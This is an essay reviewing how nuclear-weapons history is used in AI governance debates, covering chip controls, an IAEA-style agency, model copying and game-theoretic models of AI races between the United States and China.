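People who compare AI with nuclear weapons usually do so to argue for a practical conclusion, such as that AI needs international inspectors or that the United States needs another Manhattan Project. Critics tend to reply that the technologies are too different for the lesson to apply. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history to discuss AI governance, and concludes that the critics partly miss the point.

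Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, found these works by searching academic databases and the open web for English-language writing that mentioned AI together with terms such as "arms control", and then following up the reference lists. She kept only works that were mainly about AI's risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear case. She dropped works that mentioned the comparison without properly examining any nuclear history or theory, and works that made no recommendations.

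The 43 works fall into four areas. Some cover the 1930s and 1940s, when physicists knew that a bomb might be possible and tried to keep their results secret or to warn governments. Others apply ideas about rivalry between states, including deterrence. A third group covers international institutions and treaties that could serve as models for AI, most often the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The newest group is about safety rules within one country. It draws on the rules for nuclear power stations, whose operators must show a regulator that certain risks stay below a fixed limit, and on the laws that decide who pays after an accident.

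Hatz's main finding is that much of this work does not need AI to closely resemble a bomb. Nuclear strategy gives writers a vocabulary for saying exactly which parts of a security dilemma are present in AI and which are missing. Nuclear history also provides warnings, such as the Baruch Plan, which suggests that rivals will reject a deal that locks in one country's lead. And it widens the range of options people are willing to discuss. Serious people proposed an international monopoly over a whole industry in 1946, so it isn't absurd to discuss one for compute.

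This defence is reasonable, but it sets a low standard. The review selected works that had drawn lessons from the nuclear case, so it is hardly surprising that they found some, and works that briefly dismissed the comparison were less likely to be included. Politicians also tend to want a design they can copy, which the three uses don't provide. Whether a nuclear design would work for AI depends a good deal on the similarities and differences between the two.

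### Feature by feature

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, listed ten features that AI and nuclear weapons share and ten that only AI has, and judged the differences more significant. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reached a similar conclusion from a shorter list. The table covers the features that come up most often.

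| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Two bombs killed at least 110,000 people in 1945 | No mass deaths; unreleased models have found weaknesses in internet cryptography |
| Range of uses | Weapons, ship engines, medicine and under 10% of the world's energy | Office work, science, programming and war, often with the same model |
| Who develops them | Governments, in all nine armed states | Mostly companies, six of which signed the White House Accord |
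| Cost | Around $30 billion in today's money for the whole Manhattan Project | Nearly $700 billion planned by four American companies for this year alone |
| Physical inputs | 8 kilograms of plutonium for a first bomb | Tens of thousands of advanced chips to train a frontier model |
| Ease of detection | Inspectors can find traces of uranium in dust | A large data centre is easy to see, but what it is computing is not |
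| Ease of copying | Every bomb needs its own plutonium or uranium | Anyone who has a model's parameters can copy them |
| Speed of change | Seven years from the first bomb to the first hydrogen bomb | Under six months from Fable 5's release to the disclosure of those cryptographic weaknesses |
| Agreement about the danger | Nearly every state has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 117 states voted to appoint the UN's scientific panel, with the United States against |

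The $30 billion comes from AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*. It is well below Zaidi and Dafoe's figure because wartime money can be converted in several ways, but either figure is a small fraction of current spending on AI. At its peak the Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of American output in a year, and $700 billion is more than 2%. The comparison makes the AI effort look somewhat larger than it is, because much of that money pays for computers that serve customers and investors hope to get it back, whereas nobody expected the atomic bomb to make a profit.

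In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, Poneman (2024), a former deputy energy secretary, thinks it is too late for governments to monopolise AI's development, mainly because of private money. He cites an estimate that the business opportunity is worth $14 quadrillion, more than a hundred times what the world produces in a year. He rightly treats the number with suspicion, but companies only have to believe a small fraction of it to keep building. In 2023, according to Klyman and Piliero, companies produced 51 notable AI models and governments produced two. Privately developed AI is still within a government's reach, as Anthropic found in June 2026. But a government that wants control has to take it from the companies, which General Groves did not have to do when he ran the Manhattan Project.

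AI has more uses than nuclear technology, and its peaceful uses are harder to tell apart from its harmful ones. Bob Latiff, a retired US Air Force major general, has said that AI is "like electricity" and will find its way into everything. Klyman and Piliero argue that this deprives AI inspectors of an advantage that nuclear inspectors have, because making a bomb requires enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, and neither has a peaceful purpose. This overstates the divide, since France extracts plutonium from spent fuel to make more fuel for its power stations. But most power stations run on uranium enriched to 5% or less, while a bomb usually needs around 90%, and an inspector can measure the difference. An inspector couldn't separate the uses of an AI model by examining its parameters, because the same model may help one chemist to design a drug and another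 to design a poison.

Horowitz and Kahn add that nuclear weapons have an all-or-nothing value, because even a crude old bomb changes how other countries treat the state that has it. They see AI as more like engines or electricity, in that a better version is worth more and merely having some version doesn't set a country apart. They allow one exception, a superintelligence that gives its first owner a lasting lead, but call the concept "ambiguous and unproven". They wrote that in June 2025, and AI has improved so quickly since then that the exception deserves more weight than they gave it. Much of the disagreement about the comparison is over how AI will advance. People who expect a decisive breakthrough think AI will become more like the bomb, while those who expect steady improvement think the resemblance is mostly rhetorical.

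### How bad, and who agrees?

Everyone had seen what nuclear weapons did, which helped the case for regulating them. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, published by the British think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) contrasted the known danger of nuclear war with the existential risk from AI, for which they saw "no hard scientific evidence". They worried that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from the harm AI was already doing, especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries.

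Their description was fair in the middle of 2023, but it is now out of date because of the Fable 5 affair and the discovery of the cryptographic weaknesses. Both events are still far from threatening the end of humanity. Today's evidence is mostly about what models can do, and much less about how often people will use them to do it or whether defenders will cope.

*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, compares AI to nuclear winter, the long disruption of climate and food supplies that might follow a nuclear war, rather than to the war itself. On this view, the harm spreads through disinformation, polarised politics and damaged trust, and nobody can identify the moment when it happened. The comparison fits existing harms rather well, but it fits badly with the case that worries governments most, in which somebody uses a model to attack a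 power grid or make a pathogen, because that would be a distinct event with a known date and death toll.

In CyberScoop's 2023 report *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who was then on OpenAI's board, said that major treaties tend to follow catastrophes, and that people who want early controls on AI are asking whether the world can skip that step. The nuclear precedent suggests that even a catastrophe may not be enough to produce a treaty. Hiroshima convinced almost everyone that the bomb was dangerous, but the United States and the Soviet Union still could not agree on what to do about it.

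### Chips and uranium

An advanced AI system needs data, algorithms and compute. The first two are information, which is nearly impossible to stop at a border, so people who want to control AI focus on the chips that provide compute. Lennart Heim, who studies computing resources, told CyberScoop that this form of governance was "the best one we have available", though not the best imaginable.

Chips can be counted partly because so few companies can make them. According to Horowitz and Kahn, Nvidia dominates the design of the most advanced AI chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company dominates their production but depends on machines from one Dutch firm, ASML. Each chip is also a separate object, so the manufacturer knows how many it made and the seller has a record of who bought them. A frontier model needs tens of thousands of these chips working together in a building with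 an enormous supply of electricity and cooling. An inspector could in principle compare the serial numbers there with sales records, much as IAEA inspectors count fuel assemblies.

The supply of chips may be easier to control than the supply of uranium. Groves could not control the world's uranium ore for long, because prospectors kept finding more. A state can build a chip factory, as China is trying hard to do, but it takes many years and a great deal of equipment that a few suppliers control.

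In other respects, chips are harder to control than uranium. Hatz summarises a 2024 analysis by Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing AI through compute but concede that the comparison with uranium has limits. Chips are not radioactive, so smuggling them leaves no radioactive traces for inspectors to find. Horowitz and Kahn point to reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. A company can also use chips in another country by renting computer time over the internet, whereas building a bomb requires physical possession of the uranium.

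The most awkward difference is that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to train an AI model to a given level of ability. Physics roughly fixes how much plutonium goes into a bomb, so an agency can plan its inspections around 8 kilograms for decades. If the compute requirement halved every year, a model that takes 80,000 chips to train today would take 40,000 next year and 10,000 in three years, and an inspector who watched only for clusters of 80,000 would miss it. Developers might also avoid inspection by training a model without putting all the chips in one conspicuous building. CyberScoop describes an early sign of this from 2022, when researchers at the company Together trained a model on assorted chips linked by slow internet connections. The model was small even for that time.

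Supporters of chip controls can reply that better algorithms also help the company with the most chips, which can use them to stay ahead. That is true, but it changes the purpose of the controls, because they are better at preserving somebody's lead than at keeping a particular dangerous ability out of everyone else's hands. Horowitz and Kahn similarly say that export controls gain time, and that the question is how to use it. Fu Cong would presumably see preserving the lead as the whole purpose.

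### The copied model

The comparison between AI chips and uranium is weakest after training has finished. Each bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, but a trained model can be copied without the chips that produced it. Although training may take tens of thousands of chips running for months, the result is a file, and one copy of a large model can run on a single powerful server. Anyone who steals or downloads the file therefore gets the benefit of all those chips without having owned them, and an inspector would not detect this even with a perfect count of chips.

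"All it takes is one person to leak the model," Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told CyberScoop. Open-weight models don't need to be leaked, because their developers publish the parameters. Klyman and Piliero note that people who have the parameters can also cheaply remove a developer's safeguards by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on data they choose. They observed in 2024 that many models just one generation behind the best were free to download.

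Bomb blueprints are also information, and spies did copy them. But a thief with a blueprint still has to get the plutonium, which is difficult and visible work. Someone who steals a trained AI model can skip that kind of work because the developer has already done it.

Controlling chips still limits what a thief can do with a stolen model on a large scale. A government that wanted to run a million copies to work on weapons or operate a censorship system would need a great many chips, and other countries might notice. One person who wants help with a pathogen doesn't need many chips, so chip controls do little to stop the lone user people often cite when arguing for such controls. They are most useful against the states that are best able to evade them.

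Capable AI may spread even without theft. Horowitz and Kahn argue that if freely available models close behind the leaders are good enough for most business, military and criminal purposes, states will have much less reason to hoard controlled chips, and limiting the newest models will achieve less. The Fable 5 affair supports their argument if Anthropic was right that weaker models could find the same flaws.

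### An atomic agency for AI

In May 2023, Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. An international authority would inspect projects above a certain level of capability or compute, require audits and test for compliance with safety standards. António Guterres soon backed the idea of an agency modelled on the IAEA. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, cited the same model in 2025 when an interviewer asked him about ending up like Oppenheimer.

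In Scharre's version, the agency would track where advanced chips went, license the data centres that train models and monitor who was training very capable ones. In return, countries that joined would get easier access to strong models for peaceful purposes, such as scientific research, but not for making biological weapons. This copies the IAEA's bargain of help in return for inspection.

Afina and Lewis object that the agency's methods would not work for AI, because inspectors need something to measure, such as traces of plutonium, and AI is software with widespread uses. But Baker, in a study of nuclear verification reported by Hatz, argues that checking an AI agreement might be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already solved, if governments prepare the methods in advance and concentrate on hardware. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part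 II)*, also think that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop and release frontier models. Both sides can be right because they are talking about different targets. Inspectors have a decent chance of monitoring the few places that train frontier models, but almost no chance of tracking a model after its developer has published it.

Nuclear experience also suggests that inspection doesn't have to be perfect. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) advises people working on AI agreements to avoid planning for the worst case, and to start the technical work even when a political opportunity seems unlikely. An inspection system that has to catch every cheat will never satisfy anybody. The IAEA has never claimed to do that, and its failure in Iraq led to better rules.

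Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the charity Longview Philanthropy, told CyberScoop that most states like the IAEA because it helps them with radiotherapy, power plants and the like, and that it was unclear what an AI agency could offer that the market would not. This objection looked stronger in 2023, before China's World AI Cooperation Organization attracted members with offers of help. Countries would probably join an agency that had good models to share. It is less certain that they would accept inspection in exchange, and the countries that most need inspecting have their own models.

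Horowitz and Kahn call the nuclear system "essentially an export cartel" that lets some countries have nuclear materials and keeps others out. A cartel works only while its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. They doubt this will stay true of chips, because being cut off is so damaging that China has a strong reason to make its own. Hatz found other objections repeated across the literature, including that the IAEA is weak when a country defies it and that institutions move slowly compared with AI. Nuclear institutions did form slowly, with the IAEA opening twelve years after Hiroshima and governments signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty eleven years after that.

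Robichaud responds to the general pessimism by arguing that nuclear controls also "started off really weak" and improved. Eighty years on, only nine states have the bomb, and none has used it in war since 1945. He admits that luck played a part. But the system is now getting weaker. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania institute that Horowitz directs, argues that treaties like those of the superpower era are unlikely to work in a world with three nuclear "peers". It also finds that concern about AI has created some momentum for reducing nuclear risks, so the nuclear field may have something to learn from AI too.

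Critics of the atomic model usually suggest alternatives. Afina and Lewis favour an international scientific body like the one for climate change, and a regulator that would oversee the release of products in stages, like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Horowitz and Kahn also name the FDA, along with the agencies that set standards for aviation and telecommunications. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is the harder and more urgent job.

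The UN has in effect followed the climate model, since its panel reviews research and does not carry out inspections. The FDA is a stranger suggestion for anyone worried about central control, because it can keep a company's product off the market, and the IAEA has no comparable power over an American firm. The drug model may sound milder than the nuclear one while giving one government much more authority.

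### One person's decision

Gibbons argues that writers on the nuclear comparison have neglected three parts of it: who has the authority to act, what safety means in each field, and the effect of calling AI a new Manhattan Project. Her point about authority is the most original. In the United States, the president alone can decide to launch nuclear weapons, and an aide stays close by with the equipment needed to do so from anywhere. Gibbons sees similar authority in the heads of frontier AI companies, each of whom can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people.

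Gibbons acknowledges the limits of comparing a model release to a missile launch. A missile kills people within half an hour, as the president intends, while a model does its harm later, through users the company has never met. She quotes a recent *Foreign Affairs* article criticizing the nuclear comparison, in which two experts say that the nuclear world has "no comparable analog" to releasing a powerful capability that the public can use and improve. That is a fair objection to treating a release like a launch. Public use and improvement also make a release harder to undo, at least for an open-weight model.

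AI still resembles nuclear weapons in how it concentrates responsibility. Most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, according to polling that Gibbons cites. Members of Congress have proposed limits on it, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree. The case for requiring a second person is stronger for AI. Defenders of sole authority say that a president may have only minutes before enemy missiles arrive, but no company needs to release a model within minutes, so a board, an auditor or a regulator has time to object. Their objection might not hold, however. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he was back in charge within five days.

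The most useful nuclear lessons for AI safety may be modest ones. Klyman and Piliero recall that the Americans shared with the Soviet Union the idea of permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from using a weapon without a code. Each side benefited if the other's weapons were harder to set off without permission. Klyman and Piliero would like the United States and China to share similar safety technology for AI. But a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better product or weapon, whereas a lock does not improve a bomb. Hatz also reports, from Ding's study of nuclear safety cooperation, that more complex technology requires more trust between rivals, because explaining how a safeguard works can reveal secrets.

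The Manhattan Project framing is the weakest part of the comparison. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI* contrasts a government-owned bomb, built to win a war Congress had declared, with the Genesis Mission, which relies on private partners and commercial terms that officials have yet to settle. It argues that the language of a wartime weapons programme makes ordinary questions about money and oversight sound naive. Some specialists find the phrase confusing, including the nuclear expert whose remark became the title of PC Gamer's *I don't know what it means to have a Manhattan Project*. The original project's scientists had also done what the army asked once the bomb worked, but nobody has said what a finished AI would be.

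A paper from OpenAI suggests a looser parallel with the early Cold War as a whole, when several powerful new technologies made governments rethink their security. This comparison is more sensible because it doesn't treat AI as a single device. But it is vague enough to support almost any policy, and OpenAI has a stake in how governments think about AI.

### Which conclusions carry over

A conclusion drawn from nuclear history still applies to AI if it depends on how governments and people behave, but usually doesn't if it depends on the properties of plutonium.

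The comparison holds well for secrecy, which is unreliable in both cases. Hatz reports that Ord uses the Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue against leaving AI safety work until just before somebody builds a very powerful system, because even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, rivals would be close behind and there would be little time. The argument is stronger for AI, since a spy who copied a model would have the finished product. The political lesson of the Baruch Plan also applies to AI. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz also reviews, conclude that rivals cannot be expected to see an agreement as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Chinese and American leaders would need a similar shared interest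 to reach an agreement on AI.

AI developers also seem to share some motives with the scientists who built the atomic bomb. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, searched Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* for the reasons scientists built something they knew could wipe out humanity, and found them "eerily similar" to arguments AI developers give today. Tallarita infers that if superintelligence is possible, somebody is extremely likely to build it. The resemblance is worth taking seriously, but the inference is too strong. It rests on one case, in which many of the scientists feared Hitler would get the bomb first, during a war that was already killing millions.

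Several other conclusions drawn from nuclear weapons do not apply to AI. The IAEA's method of accounting for every kilogram of nuclear material would not work for models that anybody can copy, though something like it may work for the chips that train them. The small number of nuclear states is no evidence that few will hold AI, because the reasons the bomb stayed rare are mostly absent for AI. The history of the bomb also does not show that the first country to build advanced AI will gain lasting power, and the American nuclear monopoly itself lasted only four years. Superintelligence may turn out to give such power, but that would need a separate argument.

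### If AI is as dangerous as the bomb, should a few states hold it?

The nine states with nuclear weapons have them because they managed to build them, not because anyone chose them for their wisdom. Yet their example makes it seem natural to conclude, as many people do, that AI is so dangerous that only a few governments can be trusted with it. The good record of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a reason to think that nine nuclear-armed states are safer than twenty-five, but not that these nine were the right ones or that nine is better than none.

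People have drawn different conclusions from the same danger. The consultants of 1946 wanted an international authority to hold the technology. Supporters of the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, which Afina and Lewis mention, think nobody should have them. Someone who believes AI is as dangerous as a hydrogen bomb could consistently want a world agency, a ban, or strict licensing of private companies, so the conclusion that a few states should hold it needs additional premises.

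Whether it is safer for fewer people to hold AI depends on the kind of danger. If the worry is that a terrorist will use a model to make a pathogen, having fewer holders helps. If the worry is that a very capable system will act in ways its makers cannot control, moving it from a company to an army does not make it safer, and secrecy might make the problem harder to notice. If the worry is that whoever holds AI will use it to dominate everybody else, a small group of holders is the danger. Nuclear weapons mostly raise the worries about terrorism and domination, since a bomb has no plans of its own, which is probably why people who reason from the bomb tend to forget the risk of losing control of the system.

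Countries that joined a similar arrangement for AI as junior members would give up far more than they did under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and would have far more to gain by cheating. The treaty took away a weapon but let them keep the peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Giving up advanced AI could mean giving up better medicine, research and industry as well as weapons, and no inspector could neatly separate them. The premise that excluded countries would lose little is therefore weaker for AI.

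A reader's reply to *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a better reason to expect state control. Nuclear weapons, unlike electricity and the internet, had a single part that was very hard to get, and the most advanced AI may too, in the form of huge computing clusters and closely guarded parameters. A government that sees such a chokepoint will want to protect it from foreign spies, and will become more and more involved. This prediction is quite plausible, but governments might act this way even if AI were much less dangerous than the bomb.

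Scharre's proposal suggests a way to limit who holds the most dangerous models without limiting who benefits from them, since millions of people can use a model that runs on someone else's computers. That was never possible with nuclear weapons. But the users would still depend on the goodwill of the holder and its government, as Anthropic's customers found when they lost access to Fable 5.

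## Is there an AI arms race, and what would make it dangerous?

The United States and China are in a technology race over AI by almost any standard, since each is hurrying to get ahead of the other. They are also in an arms race over some military uses of AI. It is much less clear that both governments are racing to build superintelligence, which is what many Americans mean by "the AI race".

### What the two countries are doing

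American officials say openly that they are racing. The White House titled its July 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race*. Donald Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins with AI wins," while playing down the need to slow the technology, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its AI Plus policy, from August 2025, is mostly about getting factories, hospitals and offices to use AI, with targets for 2027 and 2030.

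American companies are spending far more than Chinese ones. In February 2025 Alibaba, one of the biggest spenders in China, promised about $53 billion over three years, less than a tenth of what four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. But American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, so the gap is weaker evidence about Chinese ambitions than it seems.

Those controls have produced something close to a security dilemma. American officials said in 2022 that they wanted to keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons. China put more money into making its own chips, which gave Washington another reason to worry. But in December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a powerful chip though not its best, to approved Chinese customers if the US government got 25% of the revenue. This suggests that the US government doesn't see these chips purely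 as weapons.

The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, close enough for Chinese companies to hope to catch up and for the Americans to fear that they will. When Dario Amodei announced a slowdown at Anthropic in September 2026, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk", ABC News reports.

The best evidence of an arms race comes from the armed forces. In 2023 the Pentagon started a programme called Replicator to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, and said it was responding to the size of China's forces. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon" and accused the United States of stirring up competition between major countries. Each military can justify its own budget by pointing to the other.

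### Does China want the same prize?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that talk of a race to superintelligence badly overstates what China is pursuing. He sees little evidence that the Chinese state is trying to build superintelligence first and gain a decisive advantage over everybody else. China's policies mostly concern the use of AI in the economy. The story of a race that America must win comes largely from Americans, and it suits people who want faster development and fewer rules. Ó hÉigeartaigh worries that the story could come true, since Beijing would have good reason to start racing if it saw Washington trying to win a race for permanent dominance.

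People who believe there is a race have some answers to sceptics. The founder of DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, has said that its goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Alibaba's chief executive went further in September 2025 and described superintelligence as the eventual aim. The Chinese state could quickly give these companies strong support if it chose to. Published plans are also a poor guide to secret programmes, just as American policy papers in 1943 would not have revealed the Manhattan Project.

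Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument seems right about the Chinese government's public priorities but less convincing about Chinese companies. It may also be out of date. AI improved so much between 2025 and late 2026 that the government may no longer see superintelligence as an American fantasy, and outsiders would be slow to find out.

There is a little experimental evidence on whether talk of a race changes opinions. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults and randomly gave some of them a short message to read before asking about policy towards China. The message said either that the United States had to stay ahead, that an arms race would be dangerous, or that AI's risks were a problem for all of humanity. The messages mostly made little difference, but the one about the dangers of an arms race reduced support for investing more in military AI.

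This is mildly reassuring, because patriotic race talk did not make participants more hawkish. But they read only a few sentences, years before most of them had used a chatbot. Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry is closer to what happens when officials in two governments hear the same story from their advisers for years, which the experiment could not test.

### Trading safety for speed

A fast race becomes dangerous when going faster means taking fewer precautions and the harm from an accident falls on everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this, which most later work on AI races takes as a starting point.

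In the model, each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so each unit of safety slows the team by the same amount. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Only the winner's safety level affects this risk.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

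Suppose that there are two teams, that both know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead by *D*. The leader picks a safety level *s*. The follower can then do one of two things:

- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the follower values that success at 1 − *e*, so its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can overtake, by setting its own safety just below *s* − *D*. Its AI then works with a probability of about *s* − *D*, and it values that success at 1, so its expected payoff is about *s* − *D*.

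Overtaking is worthwhile if *s* − *D* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of at most *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* comes to more than that. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.2, it produces these results:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Follower's expected payoff, whether or not it overtakes |
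|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 |

The leader, its lead and the technology are the same in all three rows. The rows differ only in how much the teams mind losing, and that difference changes the chance of disaster from 80% to zero.

Because safety depends on *D* divided by *e*, doubling the lead helps as much as halving enmity. This is an argument for American chip controls, which may lengthen the American lead, but the controls also make China more hostile. If they lengthened the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader could still maintain a safety level of only 0.4. Nobody knows the real numbers, but Trump's remark that whoever wins with AI wins suggests that *e* is fairly high, and Chinese leaders who believed it would have reason to feel the same enmity.

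### Information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make the race more dangerous. Suppose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1. If two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, it rises to about 67%. Teams that learn they are far apart can take more precautions, but teams that learn they are close drop nearly all of theirs, and on average the added danger outweighs the added safety.

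Adding more teams usually raises the chance of disaster too. With five teams in the same conditions, the chance under the paper's formulas is 80% without information and about 83% with it. An exception occurs when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Weak teams then take most of the risks, and with more teams, the winner is less likely to be a weak one.

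*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed concerns about safety. Very few of these could compete with the leading laboratories today, so the race has far fewer serious contestants. Armstrong and colleagues thought the most useful way to reduce the number of contestants was to encourage groups to merge. If groups kept merging until only one team was left, the result would be the concentrated control over AI that some people fear.

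### When safety research raises the risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows that in a race between states, making a dangerous technology safer sometimes increases the total danger.

In their model, two states learn about a technology over time. Each can wait, deploy a modest version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build, which improves its chance of winning but also raises the risk of a disaster for both. Suppose, for illustration, that the powerful version has a 40% chance of causing a disaster and the modest one has a 5% chance. Both states consider 40% too risky and use the modest version. Then researchers find a way to reduce the 40% to 15%. The powerful version is now tempting enough to use, so the risk the two states face rises from 5% to 15%.

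Economists call this risk compensation, as when a driver goes faster because the car has better brakes. According to Stafford and colleagues, it can weaken or reverse the benefit of safety research when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies. If they already are, they have no restraint left to abandon, so better safety reduces the risk. Past a certain point, further safety improvements always reduce the total risk. That point comes sooner when the rivals are more hostile, because hostile rivals need less encouragement to take big risks.

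Safety research is still a good idea, but it works better alongside some limit on what states or companies may deploy. Without one, they can use every gain in safety to go faster.

In the same model, the state that is behind waits until it has caught up before taking risks if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is very weak. But if the rivals are very hostile and it is fairly close behind, it cuts corners to get ahead, and the race becomes safer if it catches up. This differs from the simpler model, in which a close race is always the dangerous kind.

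*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) partly supports the point about laggards. In the experiment, people played a game in which they chose between safe and unsafe development, and the unsafe option was faster. Players responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. According to the paper, competition drove these choices, and the players' general appetite for risk does not explain them on its own. A low-stakes game differs greatly from a government's decision about a superintelligence project, but real laggards seem unlikely to be calmer than the players were.

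Racing can also slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racers pass through each level of capability more quickly, leaving researchers less time to study systems at that level. Competition also moves people and AI systems from safety work to improving capabilities and fending off rivals. Those who want America to win the race so that it can then make AI safe are betting that less safety work will be enough.

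### Newer models

The economist Li Gan roughly estimates the effect of time in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Gan models three companies going through a takeoff, the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its compute to spend on research that makes models more capable. Knowledge about safety builds up every month, so a company that reaches a given level of capability later is better prepared for it.

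When the companies race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Under a common rule that serves their joint interests, it lasts 69 months and the chance is about 4%. If a rule made every company spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, but left them free to race, the chance would only fall to about 54%.

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Both are assumptions, so they are not evidence that catastrophe is likely. The model is more useful for explaining why the companies go so fast. They want to win the commercial prize, and each bears only part of the danger it adds. Gan finds that the contest for the prize explains about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

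Gan also finds that restraint by one company achieves much less than a rule for all of them, because its rivals slow down only partly. This is a reason to expect less from the slowdowns that Amodei and Altman announced in September. In the model, if every company published its discoveries immediately, they would all slow to the coordinated pace, since nobody could get ahead. This gives some support to Fu Cong's case for open-source AI, although real companies publish late and keep much to themselves. Gan also defines catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so the analysis leaves out the harm that criminals or terrorists could do with published AI models.

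Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when competitors would hold back without being forced to. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. There is no risk of disaster as long as both firms stay below the threshold. If either goes above it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

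Whether two equally advanced firms do better by pacing themselves or by racing together depends on how fast racing would make their profits grow, how fast safety advances, and how much disaster risk racing would create. Suppose that racing at full speed would make their profits grow by 20% a year, and that safety advances at half that speed. Pacing means moving at half speed, which would reduce their profit growth to 10% a year. They do better by pacing if racing would expose them to a disaster risk equivalent to more than about 10% a year.

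That is what is best for the firms jointly, but each might still want to cheat. Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms race when the risk is low. When it is high, only pacing is stable. In between, either can be stable, and a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. Their model is about companies, but they think it may also apply to the United States and China. If it does, Ó hÉigeartaigh's fear would be justified in the middle range, because the belief that China is racing could be enough to start the race.

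Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, since a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. The earlier finding that information is dangerous comes from Armstrong's model, in which teams make one choice and cannot react afterwards, so they can use information only to cut safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms, however, keep watching each other, and a firm has less reason to cheat if it knows its rival will notice. Relations between Washington and Beijing are more like Fudenberg and Koh's model, which strengthens the case for verification.

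*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to two states choosing between racing to superintelligence and pausing. It works out how harmful the bad outcomes must be before pausing is in a state's own interest. The leading state may be able to pause while it is still ahead, but the trailing state is tempted to cut corners to catch up.

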